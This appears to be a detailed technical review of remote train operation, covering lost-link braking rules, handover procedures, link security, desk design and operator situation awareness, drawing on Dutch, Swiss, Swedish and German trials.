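Suppose the train is travelling at 120 km/h and the operator may drive at no more than 80 km/h. At a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, the software needs about 16 seconds and 440 metres to slow down before it can pass control. That is acceptable for a planned handover but far too slow if the operator has just seen someone on the track. The monitoring operator can therefore brake without waiting for the transfer.

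This design also keeps more protection than the Dutch one, in which the operator appears to lose the software's obstacle monitoring after taking over. In several of the European use cases, the human is meant to take over only the functions that have failed. If obstacle detection fails, for example, the train brakes and alerts the operator, who checks that the driving cameras work, takes control and may then engage ATO again. The operator watches for obstacles while the software applies power and brakes. This works only if the fault has not also disabled the operator's video, so one of the earlier specifications that Inzirillo and colleagues cite requires a camera independent of the perception system.

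Transfers between two humans are more contentious. If one operator is monitoring a train while another person drives it, the use cases let the monitoring operator brake in an emergency, which forces a takeover. Some partners objected that this undermines the responsibility of the person in control. Inzirillo and colleagues reply with a scenario in which the monitoring operator sees someone on the track but must request control before braking. The request further distracts the driver, who has not noticed the person, and the train hits them when earlier braking might have saved them. This argument is convincing for braking, since an unnecessary stop is normally much less serious than a death, but it would be much weaker for a command to apply power.

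### Handing control back

Returning control to an autonomous train requires stricter checks than transferring it to a remote operator. In the European use cases, a monitoring operator can take control without anyone's agreement if the train has stopped with a fault and nobody is controlling it, because it may already be delaying other trains. Before the operator can give control back, the train's software must confirm that it can drive safely.

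The operator requests handback by holding down the same button. The software then checks that the sensors and the perception and mission modules are healthy, that ATO is ready and has a mission, and that the sensors can see far enough. It also checks that any later alarm will reach a human. If a check fails, the operator stays in control. If the train is moving too fast for autonomous running, the software engages ATO and slows the train before completing the transfer. This procedure is meant to prevent a gap in which neither the operator nor the software is in control.

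Using one button for all of this simplifies the controls but is risky. A short press claims control or agrees to another person's claim. A long press refuses a claim if one is pending, and otherwise asks the software to take over. Suppose a remote operator is driving and a colleague claims control. The operator holds down the button to refuse, but the claim expires a moment before the press registers. Under the published rules, the train would treat the refusal as a request to hand control back to the software, and if its checks passed, it would start driving itself.

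Reviewers also found that a single short press could start a handover by accident. They suggested a double press or separate buttons. Inzirillo and colleagues could not find a solution everyone accepted, so they renamed the action a "safe push" and left its design to later human-factors work.

The Dutch arrangements were simpler. In remotely supervised GoA2, pressing the ATO button was enough. In GoA4, the safety driver sometimes handed control back to the mission software after moving the train, although some handbacks failed. The fallback results describe remote operators driving on after a takeover but do not report them returning control to the mission software.

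### When the link fails

During remote driving, the remote operation centre in Utrecht continually updates a signal called a *life word*. If the Dutch train receives no valid update for two seconds, its software applies the full-service brake and cancels the remote driving status and all earlier commands from the desk. It keeps braking until the train has stopped, the parking brake is on and no cab is active. The same happens if the delay rises above two seconds.

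The safety driver can end this state by inserting the cab key and taking over. The remote operator can also resume control once the connection has returned and the desk's power and brake lever is at zero. The train has deleted the old commands, but if the lever were still set to power, the first new message would demand power again.

At high speed, the distance the train covers in the two seconds is only a small part of its stopping distance. The following figures use the train's maximum deceleration of 1.1 metres per second squared and the speed limits in the yard, in stations and on the open line between Hengelo and Enschede.

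| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 11 m | 14 m | 25 m | 7 s |
| 40 km/h | 22 m | 56 m | 78 m | 12 s |
| 125 km/h | 69 m | 548 m | 617 m | 34 s |

The last row is optimistic. Braakman and colleagues use this deceleration in calculations for speeds up to 80 km/h, and a train may not achieve it from 125 km/h or on slippery rails. At 0.7 metres per second squared, the braking distance from 125 km/h rises to about 860 metres. The figures also leave out the time the brakes take to build up force. And if the operator's last command was for power, the train may keep accelerating until the two seconds are over.

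For those 34 seconds, nobody in Utrecht can see the track or sound the horn. Train protection still enforces its limits, but on a train without working obstacle detection or a person on board, nothing can react to someone standing on the rails. The train is already braking as hard as its service brake allows, so the operator could do little more than warn people.

Each second cut from the limit would save about 35 metres at 125 km/h but would cause more needless stops. Delays in the trial occasionally reached 1.2 seconds, so a one-second limit would have stopped trains that the two-second limit allowed to continue. Braakman and colleagues report one run in which the connection failed for a few seconds and the train braked as intended. They call this an emergency brake, but the design specifies the full-service brake.

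Inzirillo and colleagues prefer to slow the train before the link becomes unusable. Up to a normal delay *T*ₙ, the train may run at its full permitted speed *V*. Between *T*ₙ and a critical delay *T*꜀, the permitted speed falls in a straight line to a lower value *V*꜀:

*v*(*T*) = *V* − (*V* − *V*꜀) × (*T* − *T*ₙ)/(*T*꜀ − *T*ₙ)

The use cases do not specify these values. If *V* were 120 km/h, *V*꜀ 40 km/h, *T*ₙ 0.2 seconds and *T*꜀ 0.5 seconds, a delay of 0.35 seconds would limit the train to 80 km/h. Beyond the critical delay, the limit drops sharply and the operator must keep confirming an alarm to continue. If the operator does not confirm it, the train makes an emergency stop.

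The desk has to report the age of its latest picture to the train. Between reports, the train assumes that the picture is getting older, so a missing report lowers the permitted speed just as a report of an old picture does. The desk also gives each command an expiry time, and the train stops if no newer command has arrived by then. This protects the train when the operator still has a recent picture but commands are arriving too late.

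Gradual slowing gives a train a better chance of reaching a suitable place to stop. It doesn't help when the connection fails suddenly, so the train would still need a fixed limit like the Dutch one.

### When stopping is the wrong response

A stop caused by a lost link is especially awkward because the remote operator also needs the link to move the train. Radio signals are often weak in tunnels, where passengers are hard to evacuate, and crowds beside the line can overload a public mobile network. In the Dutch trial, the safety driver could insert a key and drive on. A driverless train would have to wait for the signal to return or for a driver to reach it.

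If the link fails while a remote operator is driving, the best response depends on why the operator took over. If the onboard system was working normally, the software could in principle resume control and continue to a better stopping place. If the operator took over because obstacle detection had failed, continuing would mean running with nothing watching the track ahead. A fixed rule to stop is easier to verify, but it stops the train in both cases.

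In the European use cases, a train with a perception fault may continue only if it can still detect an impact and is on segregated track, where the probability of hitting an obstacle is below one in ten million per hour. The train reports the fault and requests a remote operator before it reaches track that does not meet this threshold. If either condition is not met, it stops and the software tells passengers to stay on board. Few ordinary main lines are likely to qualify, since the threshold rules out places where people or vehicles regularly cross the track.

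If train protection fails, one use case lets the remote operator switch off the onboard ETCS equipment, with the infrastructure manager's authorisation, and drive the train to the nearest safe place. This would clear the line and might spare passengers a long wait, but the operator would be driving with a limited view and an unreliable link, without the system that normally catches a driver's mistakes. Reviewers objected, and the earlier specifications forbid remote control without ETCS supervision. Inzirillo and colleagues kept the procedure as an exceptional measure but accepted that later work might delete it, since a railway can always send a driver, even if that takes time.

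Fire is the clearest case for keeping a train moving instead of stopping it, but Inzirillo and colleagues ran out of time to work out how a remote operator should manage a fire and left the question to later work. That work would have to settle whether the operator can delay or cancel an automatic stop, which the Dutch rules do not allow.

### Protecting the link from intruders

The remote link lets someone outside the train move it, so the train must be able to tell the real remote operation centre from an impostor. An intruder who gained control could drive the train towards people on the track or leave it standing across a level crossing. Train protection would not prevent either, because it cannot detect people or cars.

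The Dutch commands travelled over a public 4G and 5G network. Braakman and colleagues describe several layers of protection. Encryption kept outsiders from reading or altering the data, and authentication made each end prove its identity, because encryption doesn't help if the other end is an impostor. The mobile operator provided a private access point through which only the remote operation centre could reach the train's router. Firewalls at both ends blocked other traffic. The team also separated the remote link from the rest of the onboard control network, so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach the others.

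These measures protect the content of the messages better than their delivery. Under the lost-link rule, a remotely driven train stops by itself after two seconds without a valid message, so that it does not run on without a driver. But the rule also lets an attacker stop the train by jamming the radio signal, without breaking the encryption. Railways can reduce this risk with a second network or a different radio band, though a determined attacker might block the backup too.

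A genuine command to apply power could also cause harm if it arrived late or if an intruder recorded and resent it. The expiry times in the European use cases would make the train reject such a command, as long as the intruder could not alter the time stamp.

Authenticating the centre does not show who is at the desk. NS kept its desk in a room that only selected employees could enter with a badge, and the operator had to log in before choosing a train. A centre that controls many trains would need to protect its desks at least as carefully, because one stolen login could give access to all the trains.

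## What can the remote operator see and feel?

Besides looking through the windscreen, a driver in the cab feels the train pull and brake, hears the brakes release, and can lean out of a window to check a signal. A remote operator works from camera pictures and instruments, often without hearing the train or feeling it move. The pictures and instruments have to give the operator *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is happening around the train, what it means and what will happen next.

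Michel, Richard and Berdal (2024), in *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver*, examined these losses while designing a desk for future French trains. They observed nine drivers at work in regional trains and reviewed earlier research on the senses. By their account, about 70 per cent of the information a person normally processes comes through the eyes, and the other senses support them. Remote driving degrades the view and removes most of that support, so the operator must rely almost entirely on sight. A driver on board, for example, may smell a fire that a remote operator would notice late, or hear that the wheels are slipping.

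Three sets of test drives show how this affects driving. In the 92 remote-driving runs in the Netherlands in 2025, NS drivers covered about 750 km at up to 125 km/h. Braakman and colleagues tested a different driver each day, none of whom had driven remotely before. Each driver made four to seven more runs after the training runs, so the results describe people on their first day of remote driving.

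Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) ran a slower but more systematic trial in Zurich in February and March 2024. From an office a few kilometres away, 24 drivers controlled a single locomotive in the Mülligen shunting yard at up to 30 km/h. They worked through 12 scenarios, such as approaching a buffer stop or finding an object on the track, in 36 sessions, a third of them at night. Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues (2025) analysed the drivers' performance and experience in *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations*. Rappo, Wyss and Napoli (2026) added SBB's technical findings in *Results of remotely controlled shunting*.

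Neither trial had the same drivers repeat the tasks from the cab. *Remote train driving from the driver's perspective* (2025), a Swedish study, had 15 licensed drivers drive a small battery-powered prototype along 700 metres of track, once on board and once remotely. The top speed was only 25 km/h, and the study collected the drivers' opinions rather than measuring how well they drove.

### Speed, distance and movement

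Several Dutch remote operators reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125. They slowed down once they noticed or someone told them, and explained that they normally judge speed partly by feel. A train at 132 km/h needs about 12 per cent more distance to stop than one at 125 km/h.

The camera views can also give operators a misleading sense of speed. The Dutch desk showed the track through a wide lens and a zoom lens, and the train seemed to travel at different speeds in the two views. In Zurich, the locomotive seemed faster in the sharp close-up picture than on the large screens above it. Some Swiss drivers compensated by checking the speedometer much more often, which took their eyes off the track and tired them.

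The Swedish drivers described the same difficulty at very low speed. One found it "harder to judge speed from the control station", and another missed depth perception and side vision. Their video was delayed by less than 150 milliseconds, so lag can hardly explain the problem.

Stopping at an exact point was harder still. The Dutch operators had to stop at a sign on the platform at Enschede Kennispark, and some missed it by more than 20 metres. Their average error was only 0.3 metres because the team recorded stops short of the sign as positive numbers and stops beyond it as negative ones, so misses in opposite directions cancelled out.

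The Dutch figure shows only that operators had no strong tendency to stop early or late, because stops short of the sign cancel out stops past it. For example, if four trains stop 21 metres short, 20 metres past, 3 metres short and 3 metres past, their average error is 0.25 metres, although they missed by almost 12 metres on average. Most operators did stop within a short distance of the sign, but a railway needs to know the size of the misses to judge whether a train will fit its platform or siding.

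Part of the problem was the position of the cameras, which did not cover the area to the front right of the train, so the sign could disappear from the picture just when the operator needed it. Operators also often thought they were closer to a buffer stop than they were.

The Swiss drivers had a camera that showed the ground directly in front of the locomotive, and many praised it. When asked to stop one metre from a buffer stop, they stopped 1.8 metres away on average (range 0.15 to 4.6 metres). The average excludes three attempts that the safety driver ended because the locomotive was approaching too fast. All three happened in the drivers' first sessions, so practice may help.

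Seeing movement without feeling it can also make people ill. Michel and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the eyes and the balance organs of the inner ear. Braakman and colleagues asked the Dutch operators about 16 symptoms, such as nausea, dizziness and eye strain. Two operators reported none, three reported some discomfort that may have had other causes, and two reported eight to ten mild symptoms each. One researcher in the control room also felt unwell. Seven people are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but their runs lasted only about 12 minutes each, much less than a working shift.

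### Signals on a screen

Where trackside lights give permission to move, the remote operator has to read their colours from video. The Dutch engineers chose fast-responding cameras to keep the delay short. These cameras handled contrasts in brightness less well, and small errors in their colour channels made red and yellow hard to tell apart.

Steady signal lamps also seemed to flicker on camera. Some apparently pulse with the mains supply, too fast for the eye to notice. When the camera's exposures fall out of step with the pulses, the lamp looks dark for a moment. This is dangerous on Dutch railways because a flashing yellow signal means that the track ahead may be occupied and the driver must proceed on sight.

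The Swiss cameras had similar faults. Rappo and colleagues report that a red main signal appeared white on the desk's screens. The white lamps of *dwarf signals*, low signals that control movements in the yard, sometimes appeared red or green. At night, the lamps of one signal could merge into a single patch of light, so drivers took longer to recognize the signal. The drivers still correctly read every dwarf signal that was visible on their screens, but some had to get closer first.

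The Dutch team also compared the view from the desk with the view from the cab. The remote operator and the safety driver each announced a signal as soon as they were sure of it, without hearing the other. The safety driver recognised the signals earlier.

### The approach to a red signal

One Dutch operator had completed his training runs and several research runs, and had one run left before lunch. The test leader complimented him on how well he was getting used to the system. The dispatcher then let the train leave Enschede ten minutes early, and the research leader used the spare time to add a stop at Kennispark.

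The second signal after that stop was yellow, which is very unusual on this route. The operator braked lightly, as the train protection system required, but later said he had not consciously registered the signal. The next signal was red. He hesitated between yellow and red, decided it was yellow and told the crew on the train. By the time he realised his mistake, the safety driver had already increased the braking, and the train stopped at a safe distance from the signal.

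The remote desk also lacked alerts from ORBIT, an NS system that warns a driver who may not be braking hard enough for a red signal ahead. ORBIT gave two alerts during the study, for two different operators, but only in the cab.

The operator was visibly upset. He said he had never realised he was approaching a red signal, and the compliment had made him overconfident. He had been trying to drive less defensively, more as he would in the cab. Braakman and colleagues attribute the event to a combination of the colours on the screen, tiredness, his expectations from earlier runs and his unfamiliarity with the system.

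Cautious driving had been making up for the poor picture, because an operator who brakes early has time to correct a misread signal. As operators gain confidence with practice, they are likely to drive faster even though the picture is no better, so they could lose that extra time while still making such mistakes.

Braakman and colleagues count this as the study's only safety intervention in their summary, but they describe a second in their results, when an operator failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal and the safety driver stepped in. Two interventions in 92 runs by beginners are too few to establish a reliable rate, but both concerned signals and both depended on a person in the cab who could see the lamps directly.

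### An obstacle too small to see

The Swiss trial tested how well operators could find objects on the track. The hardest to find was a *brake shoe*, a metal wedge that staff place on a rail to hold parked vehicles. A vehicle that runs into one may derail.

| Object | How often the operator recognised it in time | Average distance when recognised |
|---|---|---|
| High-visibility vest on a stake, representing a person | Always | 122 m |
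| Red stop board | Always | 106 m |
| Dwarf signal unexpectedly at stop | Always | 89 m |
| Brake shoe | About one time in five | 43 m |

The last distance overstates how well operators performed because it covers only the cases in which the operator found the brake shoe. In most of the other cases, the safety driver braked before the operator had seen anything.

At a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, the locomotive needs about 50 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and a half-second video delay adds another four. At that braking rate, even an operator who first sees the shoe at 43 metres can stop in time only if the locomotive is already running below the yard's speed limit.

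The trial does not show how many drivers would have missed the shoe from the cab. The safety driver usually reacted first, but presumably knew where it was. But drivers rated this block of tasks as the hardest compared with working on the locomotive. Among those who returned for a night session, the success rate fell from 25 per cent by day to 17 per cent at night, despite the extra practice.

A bright vest used as a stand-in for a person is also easier to see than someone in dark clothing, particularly at night, so the Swiss result is not good evidence that trespassers would be seen.

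About half the drivers said in interviews that the poorer view had made them drive more slowly than they would have on the locomotive, and some estimated that they had lost up to half their speed. Driving slowly is a sensible precaution in a yard, but it uses up some of the time that remote driving is supposed to save.

### Beside and behind the train

A driver in the cab who has stopped beside a signal can lean out of the window, look in the mirror or climb down. The Swiss operators had no rear view and could not turn their cameras. In one scenario, the signal that applied to them was behind the locomotive, and they could easily mistake another signal further ahead for it. All of them realised they had to call the dispatcher, but only 65 per cent could say precisely where their locomotive was.

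An otherwise harmless gap in the remote operator's view can lead to a dangerous misunderstanding with the dispatcher. If the operator names the wrong track and another vehicle is standing there, the dispatcher may confirm the location and clear a movement for the wrong vehicle.

SBB gave half of the operators a live diagram that showed occupied tracks and the routes the dispatcher had set. Of the operators with the diagram, 57 per cent found their location, compared with 72 per cent of those without it, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The desk also had an online map, but it didn't show which way the locomotive was facing until the locomotive moved.

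Dreßler and colleagues point out that a driver who brings a locomotive into a yard already knows where it is, whereas a remote operator can suddenly find themselves in an unfamiliar place. Taking over a stranded autonomous train would create this problem. The Dutch operators, who drove the same train over the same route all day, hardly used their map.

Neither desk carried the sounds of the train. The Dutch team had expected video to be enough, so operators could hear their own horn only through the video call with the crew. SBB had installed microphones, but a warning light on the locomotive interfered with them. Drivers missed the hiss of the brakes releasing and the sound of vehicles touching as they coupled. Rappo and colleagues add that staff beside the track may signal a driver to stop with three short whistles, which an operator at a silent desk would not hear.

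Remote operators also lose ways to communicate with people outside the train. Drivers often wave to track workers to show that they have seen them. One Swiss remote operator wanted to lean out and call to people who did not react to the locomotive, but could not.

### Delay and a crowded network

*Glass-to-glass latency* is the delay between light entering the train's camera and the picture appearing on the operator's screen. Braakman and colleagues measured it by filming a precise clock on the train and comparing the time shown on the operator's screen with a matching clock in Utrecht. The delay was usually 150 to 200 milliseconds, with occasional peaks of up to 1.2 seconds.

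At 125 km/h, the train usually travels five to seven metres before the picture reaches the operator's desk, and about 42 metres with the longest delay. It travels farther while the operator reacts, the command travels back and the brakes build up force.

The Swiss delay was longer, averaging about 500 milliseconds and ranging from 300 to 750, but the locomotive was so much slower that it covered only about four metres in half a second. Operators noticed the lag and adjusted to it. Rappo and colleagues consider 500 milliseconds adequate at up to 30 km/h, provided that the delay stays nearly constant. An operator can learn to brake half a second early only if the delay is predictable. All the Swiss runs used a locomotive on its own, and the researchers warn that a locomotive pulling a heavy train would take longer to brake and so need a shorter delay.

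The worst network failure in the Dutch runs happened on a weekend test day, when the connection kept failing at the same place near Enschede station. The team eventually discovered that a music festival with 17,500 visitors was taking place next to the line. The visitors' phones were competing with the train for the public mobile network, which made remote driving impossible.

Under the two-second lost-link rule, the train then stops where the network is worst. Crowds also tend to gather when a railway is busiest. Braakman and colleagues suggest reserving part of the mobile network for the train or, as in the European use cases, lowering the speed limit when the connection worsens.

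### Arranging the desk

Most designers begin by copying the cab, because trained drivers already know where everything is. Even small differences matter, as the Swiss desk shows. Its power and brake lever returned to zero when released, whereas many drivers were used to levers that stay in place. They normally approach another vehicle by keeping the power constant and controlling the speed with a separate brake, which was awkward with this lever. Rappo and colleagues recommend levers that stay where the operator puts them. However, a lever that returns to zero has the advantage of cutting the power when the operator lets go.

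A faithful copy of the cab would still lack information that only a remote operator needs. In *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, Cogan and Milius (2023) list the quality of the data link, a diagnosis of the fault and a record of recent events. In one of their simulator tests in Berlin, 13 students with railway knowledge took over a suburban train whose automation had failed and drove it about nine kilometres at 40 km/h. They tried a replica of a locomotive's controls and a simpler joystick with buttons. In later tests, drivers had more conservative views of the system than signallers and students, so a desk that suits today's drivers may not be best for people who have never worked in a cab.

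Adding information can also make a desk worse. The Swedish researchers showed two designs to eight of their drivers. The first put the map, speedometer and rear views on one main screen, and the second added two side screens for a wider view. Five drivers preferred the second, but several found it cluttered. Some drivers found the map distracting because they knew their routes, but a driver with freight experience needed to know the exact position of a heavy train to avoid getting stuck on a slope.

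The speed display was less controversial. The Swiss team added a digital speed reading to the central screen and recommends showing tenths of a kilometre per hour. At walking pace, a change from 2.0 to 2.3 km/h can show that the locomotive is rolling downhill, which a driver on board would feel. The team also suggests a lever that vibrates when the wheels slip, a distance scale on the picture, and an automatic limit of 1 km/h for the final approach to another vehicle.

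### What better equipment can fix

Braakman and colleagues expect better cameras, screens and desks to reduce many of these problems, which is convincing for several of them. Wrong colours and flickering lamps are faults of particular cameras. More cameras can cover the blind spots, microphones can carry sound, and wipers can keep the lenses clean. Accurate positioning can show operators where the train is and which way it is facing. On lines with ETCS Level 2, the desk can display the movement authority, so the operator doesn't need to read lamps through a camera.

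Reserved bandwidth would also help when festival crowds are using the network, but not where there is no signal. Sharper pictures would need more bandwidth. To show a brake shoe at 100 metres, the distance that Rappo and colleagues recommend, in as much detail as at 43 metres, a camera with the same field of view needs about 2.3 times as many pixels in each direction, or more than five times as many in total. Compressing the video more heavily saves bandwidth but can blur the details the operator needs, so Dreßler and colleagues suggest sending only the important parts of the picture in high resolution. A zoom lens also helps, but it narrows the view.

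Software that highlights obstacles and signals could make up for some of what the operator cannot see. Michel and colleagues left artificial intelligence out of their desk for now, partly because operators might trust it too much. If the remote operator is acting as a fallback because the train's perception system has failed, the highlighting may have failed too.

The sense of movement is the hardest to restore. Dreßler and colleagues consider it impractical to use a desk that moves like a full driving simulator. They point to research on road vehicles, in which a vibrating seat helped remote drivers judge speed and engine noise helped further. Such signals may replace some of the missing information, but they do not reproduce the forces of braking. Operators can also get motion sickness when what they see conflicts with what their inner ear senses. A sharper picture does not resolve this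 conflict, and a wide, realistic view might make it worse.

Training will help with some of this. Over the day, the Dutch operators got better at stopping, and in Zurich those who returned for a second session completed almost every task except finding the brake shoe and starting at the signal behind them. Dreßler and colleagues expect drivers to get used to unfamiliar levers, but doubt that experience alone can make up for a poor view or for the difficulty of judging speed, slopes and distances. The Dutch operators' workload did not fall during the day. The researchers take this as a sign that unfamiliarity was not the main cause of the workload, though one day is too short to settle the matter.

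How much the remaining sensory losses matter depends on the job. An operator moving an empty train around a yard or rescuing a stranded one can often compensate by driving slowly, but an operator running a train at line speed on a busy route can rarely slow down.

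## Does the remote operator have time to understand and act?

How much time a remote operator has depends partly on whether the onboard automation detects the problem. If it does, it sends a takeover request, and the operator has to work out what is wrong. A train that has already stopped can usually wait while the operator does this. If the automation makes a mistake without detecting it, for example by reading a yellow signal as green, the operator has to notice the mistake without an alert and act before the train reaches the signal or obstacle.

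### Why people who only watch lose track

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem mainly in process plants, where computers ran normal production and people took over when something went wrong. She observed that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

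One of these tasks is watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited experiments, published by Norman Mackworth in 1950, showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect these faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

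Understanding a process also takes time. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators remember what they have predicted and decided from the readings, rather than the raw readings themselves, and use this to judge what to do next. Some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

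A driver in the cab builds up this knowledge by driving. They know which signal they last passed, how well the brakes have been working and why the train is late. A remote operator who has just answered a takeover request may know none of this.

Researchers call this condition being *out of the loop*. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for railways, concludes that long periods of monotonous monitoring make drivers less likely to detect anomalies or respond quickly. It cites two incidents on GoA2 systems, at Notting Hill Gate on the London Underground in 2018 and on the Bucharest metro in 2019, as examples of how boredom and monotony can contribute to mistakes. Two incidents cannot show how much more often such mistakes happen under automation than under manual driving. A simulator study by the Dutch operator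 NS also found limits to drivers' attention, which may lead railways to allow ATO only for set periods.

Remote operators have the same passive job as drivers in a GoA2 cab, but with less to keep them aware of what the train is doing. Their skills may also fade. According to the European Union's railway agency (ERA, 2022), people who mostly observe and rarely intervene lose practical knowledge as well as attention.

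### Finding the reason for a takeover request

*Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2025) reports a German online experiment that tested how well people can work out why a train needs them. Of the 160 participants, 28 were working train drivers and the others had never driven a real train.

Each participant received eight takeover requests in two blocks of four. Between requests, they monitored a simulated remote operator's screen in one block and did a demanding visual search task in the other. The search task stood in for side jobs that a railway might give operators to prevent boredom. One randomly assigned group of participants heard a plain warning tone with each request, while the other received an alert that directed their attention to the most important part of the screen.

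After each request, participants watched a ten-second video of the remote operator's screen. They had to find and understand the reason for the request within the first five seconds. It appeared in the camera picture, among the train's readings or in a notification window. The screen then went blank and they reported what they had found. Once in each block, the researchers also asked about other details of the scene, with 16 questions in all. This is a common way to measure situation awareness because people have to answer from memory.

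On average, participants recognised 5.3 of the eight reasons, or about 66 per cent. The side task reduced the odds of recognising a reason (odds ratio 0.66, *p* = 0.020), while the directed alerts raised them (odds ratio 2.18, *p* = 0.003). Neither effect is likely to be due to chance.

The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An *odds ratio* is the number that multiplies the odds when a condition changes. Suppose people with a plain tone and no side task recognise 63 per cent of the reasons. Their odds are 63/37, or 1.70. With the side task, the odds ratio is 0.66, so the odds fall to 1.70 × 0.66 = 1.12 and the recognition rate falls to 1.12/2.12, or 53 per cent. With a directed alert instead, the odds rise to 3.71 and the rate to 79 per cent.

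| | Plain tone | Directed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 63% | 79% |
| Side task | 53% | 71% |

These percentages are illustrative, since Schackmann and colleagues do not report the rate for each combination. With a starting rate of 63 per cent, the four figures average about 5.3 out of eight. In this example, directed alerts increase the number of reasons people recognise by about a quarter, rather than doubling it as the odds ratio of 2.18 might suggest. People still miss one reason in five under the best conditions.

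The table also assumes that the alerts help equally with and without the side task. *Remote Operation in Teleoperated Railways* (Schackmann, 2025), the thesis behind the experiment, partly supports this assumption, since the alerts improved recognition in both conditions.

The side task had the opposite effect on general awareness. Participants answered 52.3 per cent of the 16 questions correctly on average, and scored about 5.5 percentage points higher in the block with the side task. The difference was statistically clear, though it amounts to less than one extra question out of 16. Schackmann and colleagues suggest that the task kept people alert, so they took in more of the scene, but that they lost the first few seconds switching back from it. Someone might therefore remember the number of tracks but miss the reason for the request.

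Experience did not help participants find the reasons. When they had no side task, the drivers scored about six percentage points higher than the others on the general questions, but with only 28 drivers this could easily be chance. Everyone was new to the screen, so the drivers may have had little opportunity to use what they knew. Older participants also had lower situation awareness, according to Schackmann's thesis. A railway that staffs its control room with long-serving drivers should therefore test how quickly they can find a fault on the screen.

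The experiment did not reproduce the boredom that side tasks are supposed to relieve. On a workload scale from 0 to 200, where 100 is ideal, participants averaged 119 when they only monitored the screen and 134 when they also had the side task, so their workload was too high even without it. A real operator might wait hours for a request, and a side task could do more to keep them alert over a whole shift than it did in the experiment.

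Participants did not have to drive the train or face the consequences of a mistake, and a trained operator would know where to look. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of side tasks and alerts than about how many faults real operators would miss.

Directed alerts depend on the software identifying the problem correctly. This is easy when the train has lost its connection to the positioning system, but harder when a damaged camera falsely detects an obstacle. An alert that points to the wrong place could delay an operator more than a plain tone would, but the experiment did not test this.

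### Checking how the train reads signals

In remotely supervised GoA2, the Dutch remote operators had to catch mistakes as well as respond to requests. Software on the train read the trackside signals through a camera and converted them into speed limits for ATO. Its developers did not consider the readings reliable enough to use without human supervision. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station*, describe how the software decided when to involve the operator:

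1. **Detection.** A neural network finds the signals in the picture. The software then determines each signal's *aspect*, meaning its colour, any number beside it and whether either is flashing.
2. **Matching.** The software discards readings that do not match a signal on its digital map or that belong to another track. It also discards those with a confidence score below a threshold, which was often 70 per cent.
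3. **Scoring.** It rates the remaining readings as high or low confidence, partly by comparing them with the aspect it expects from the traffic plan.
4. **Acceptance.** It accepts high-confidence readings automatically. For low-confidence readings, it asks the operator to confirm the proposed aspect or correct it on a keypad.

The operator can also change a reading that the software has already accepted. The operator does not have to confirm every signal, but gets no prompt when the software makes the most dangerous mistakes. If the software reads a yellow signal as green with high confidence, ATO will not slow the train, and only an operator watching both the video and the display can notice the error.

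Such mistakes might also be too rare to keep anyone alert. If one confident reading in a thousand were wrong and an operator passed 200 signals in a shift, a mistake would occur about once every five shifts. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that the operator would often not be paying close attention when a mistake occurred.

Once the operator has confirmed or corrected a signal's aspect, the software does not propose a new one for that signal, because its designers did not want to annoy the operator with repeated requests. If the signal later changes, the operator must notice and enter the new aspect by hand. However, if the train has stopped at a red signal, the software proposes the new aspect and asks for confirmation so that the train can leave.

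Missing a signal's change from yellow to green only delays the train. But a dispatcher may put a green signal back to red in an emergency. If that change is missed, ATO would keep following the green aspect until the operator intervened or train protection applied the brakes. This would seldom happen at line speed, because the train passes the signal soon after reading it. The danger is greater on a slow approach, when the signal stays in view longer.

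A safer rule would have the software accept any change to a more restrictive aspect at once and ask the operator only about changes that let the train go faster. This would cause some needless braking, but a missed change could no longer leave the train running on an outdated green.

### About one second to correct a signal

The software read most signals correctly during the trial. It needed corrections mainly in difficult light, and these were hard to make in time. On average, the software could interpret a signal reliably only 30 to 40 metres before the train reached it. At 125 km/h, a train covers almost 35 metres every second, so the operator had 0.9 to 1.2 seconds to correct a reading.

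In that time, the train had to send its reading to Utrecht, and the operator had to look at the signal on the video and decide whether it matched the proposal. If it did not, the operator had to enter the colour and number, and whether each was flashing, then confirm the entry. The correction also had to reach the train before it passed the signal. The video delay alone normally took up 0.15 to 0.2 seconds.

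Braakman and colleagues found that operators generally could not complete these steps at 125 km/h. Operators succeeded only when the train was slower or the software recognised the signal earlier. The table below shows the time available from 35 metres and the recognition distances needed to give operators more time.

| Speed | Time available from 35 m | Distance for 5 seconds | Distance for 10 seconds |
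|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 3.2 s | 56 m | 111 m |
| 80 km/h | 1.6 s | 111 m | 222 m |
| 100 km/h | 1.3 s | 139 m | 278 m |
| 125 km/h | 1.0 s | 174 m | 347 m |

The trial did not establish how long a correction takes. Five seconds seems reasonable for an operator who is already watching, and ten for one who has to look up from something else.

Braakman and colleagues suggest either better sensors with more zoom or a lower speed of 80 to 100 km/h. The lower speed would give the operator little more than an extra half second at best. To give the operator five seconds from 35 metres, the train would have to slow to about 25 km/h.

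Better zoom might not be enough either. Braakman and colleagues explain that the camera detects the signal in time, but the software cannot determine whether the signal applies to the train's own track until the train is closer. A sharper picture does not solve this if the software cannot determine where the track leads, so a more accurate map and better estimates of the track's course may be as useful as a longer lens.

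Bainbridge wrote that if people don't have time to carry out all the necessary actions, designers should automate some of them. On the Dutch train, the software could assume the most restrictive plausible signal aspect whenever its confidence is low and let the operator relax the restriction. A late answer would then delay the train but would not be dangerous.

### Waiting to see whether the train will brake

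The operator who braked for a red signal because ATO had not started braking faced a different kind of time limit. Braking immediately might stop the train unnecessarily, but waiting would leave less distance to stop if ATO had failed.

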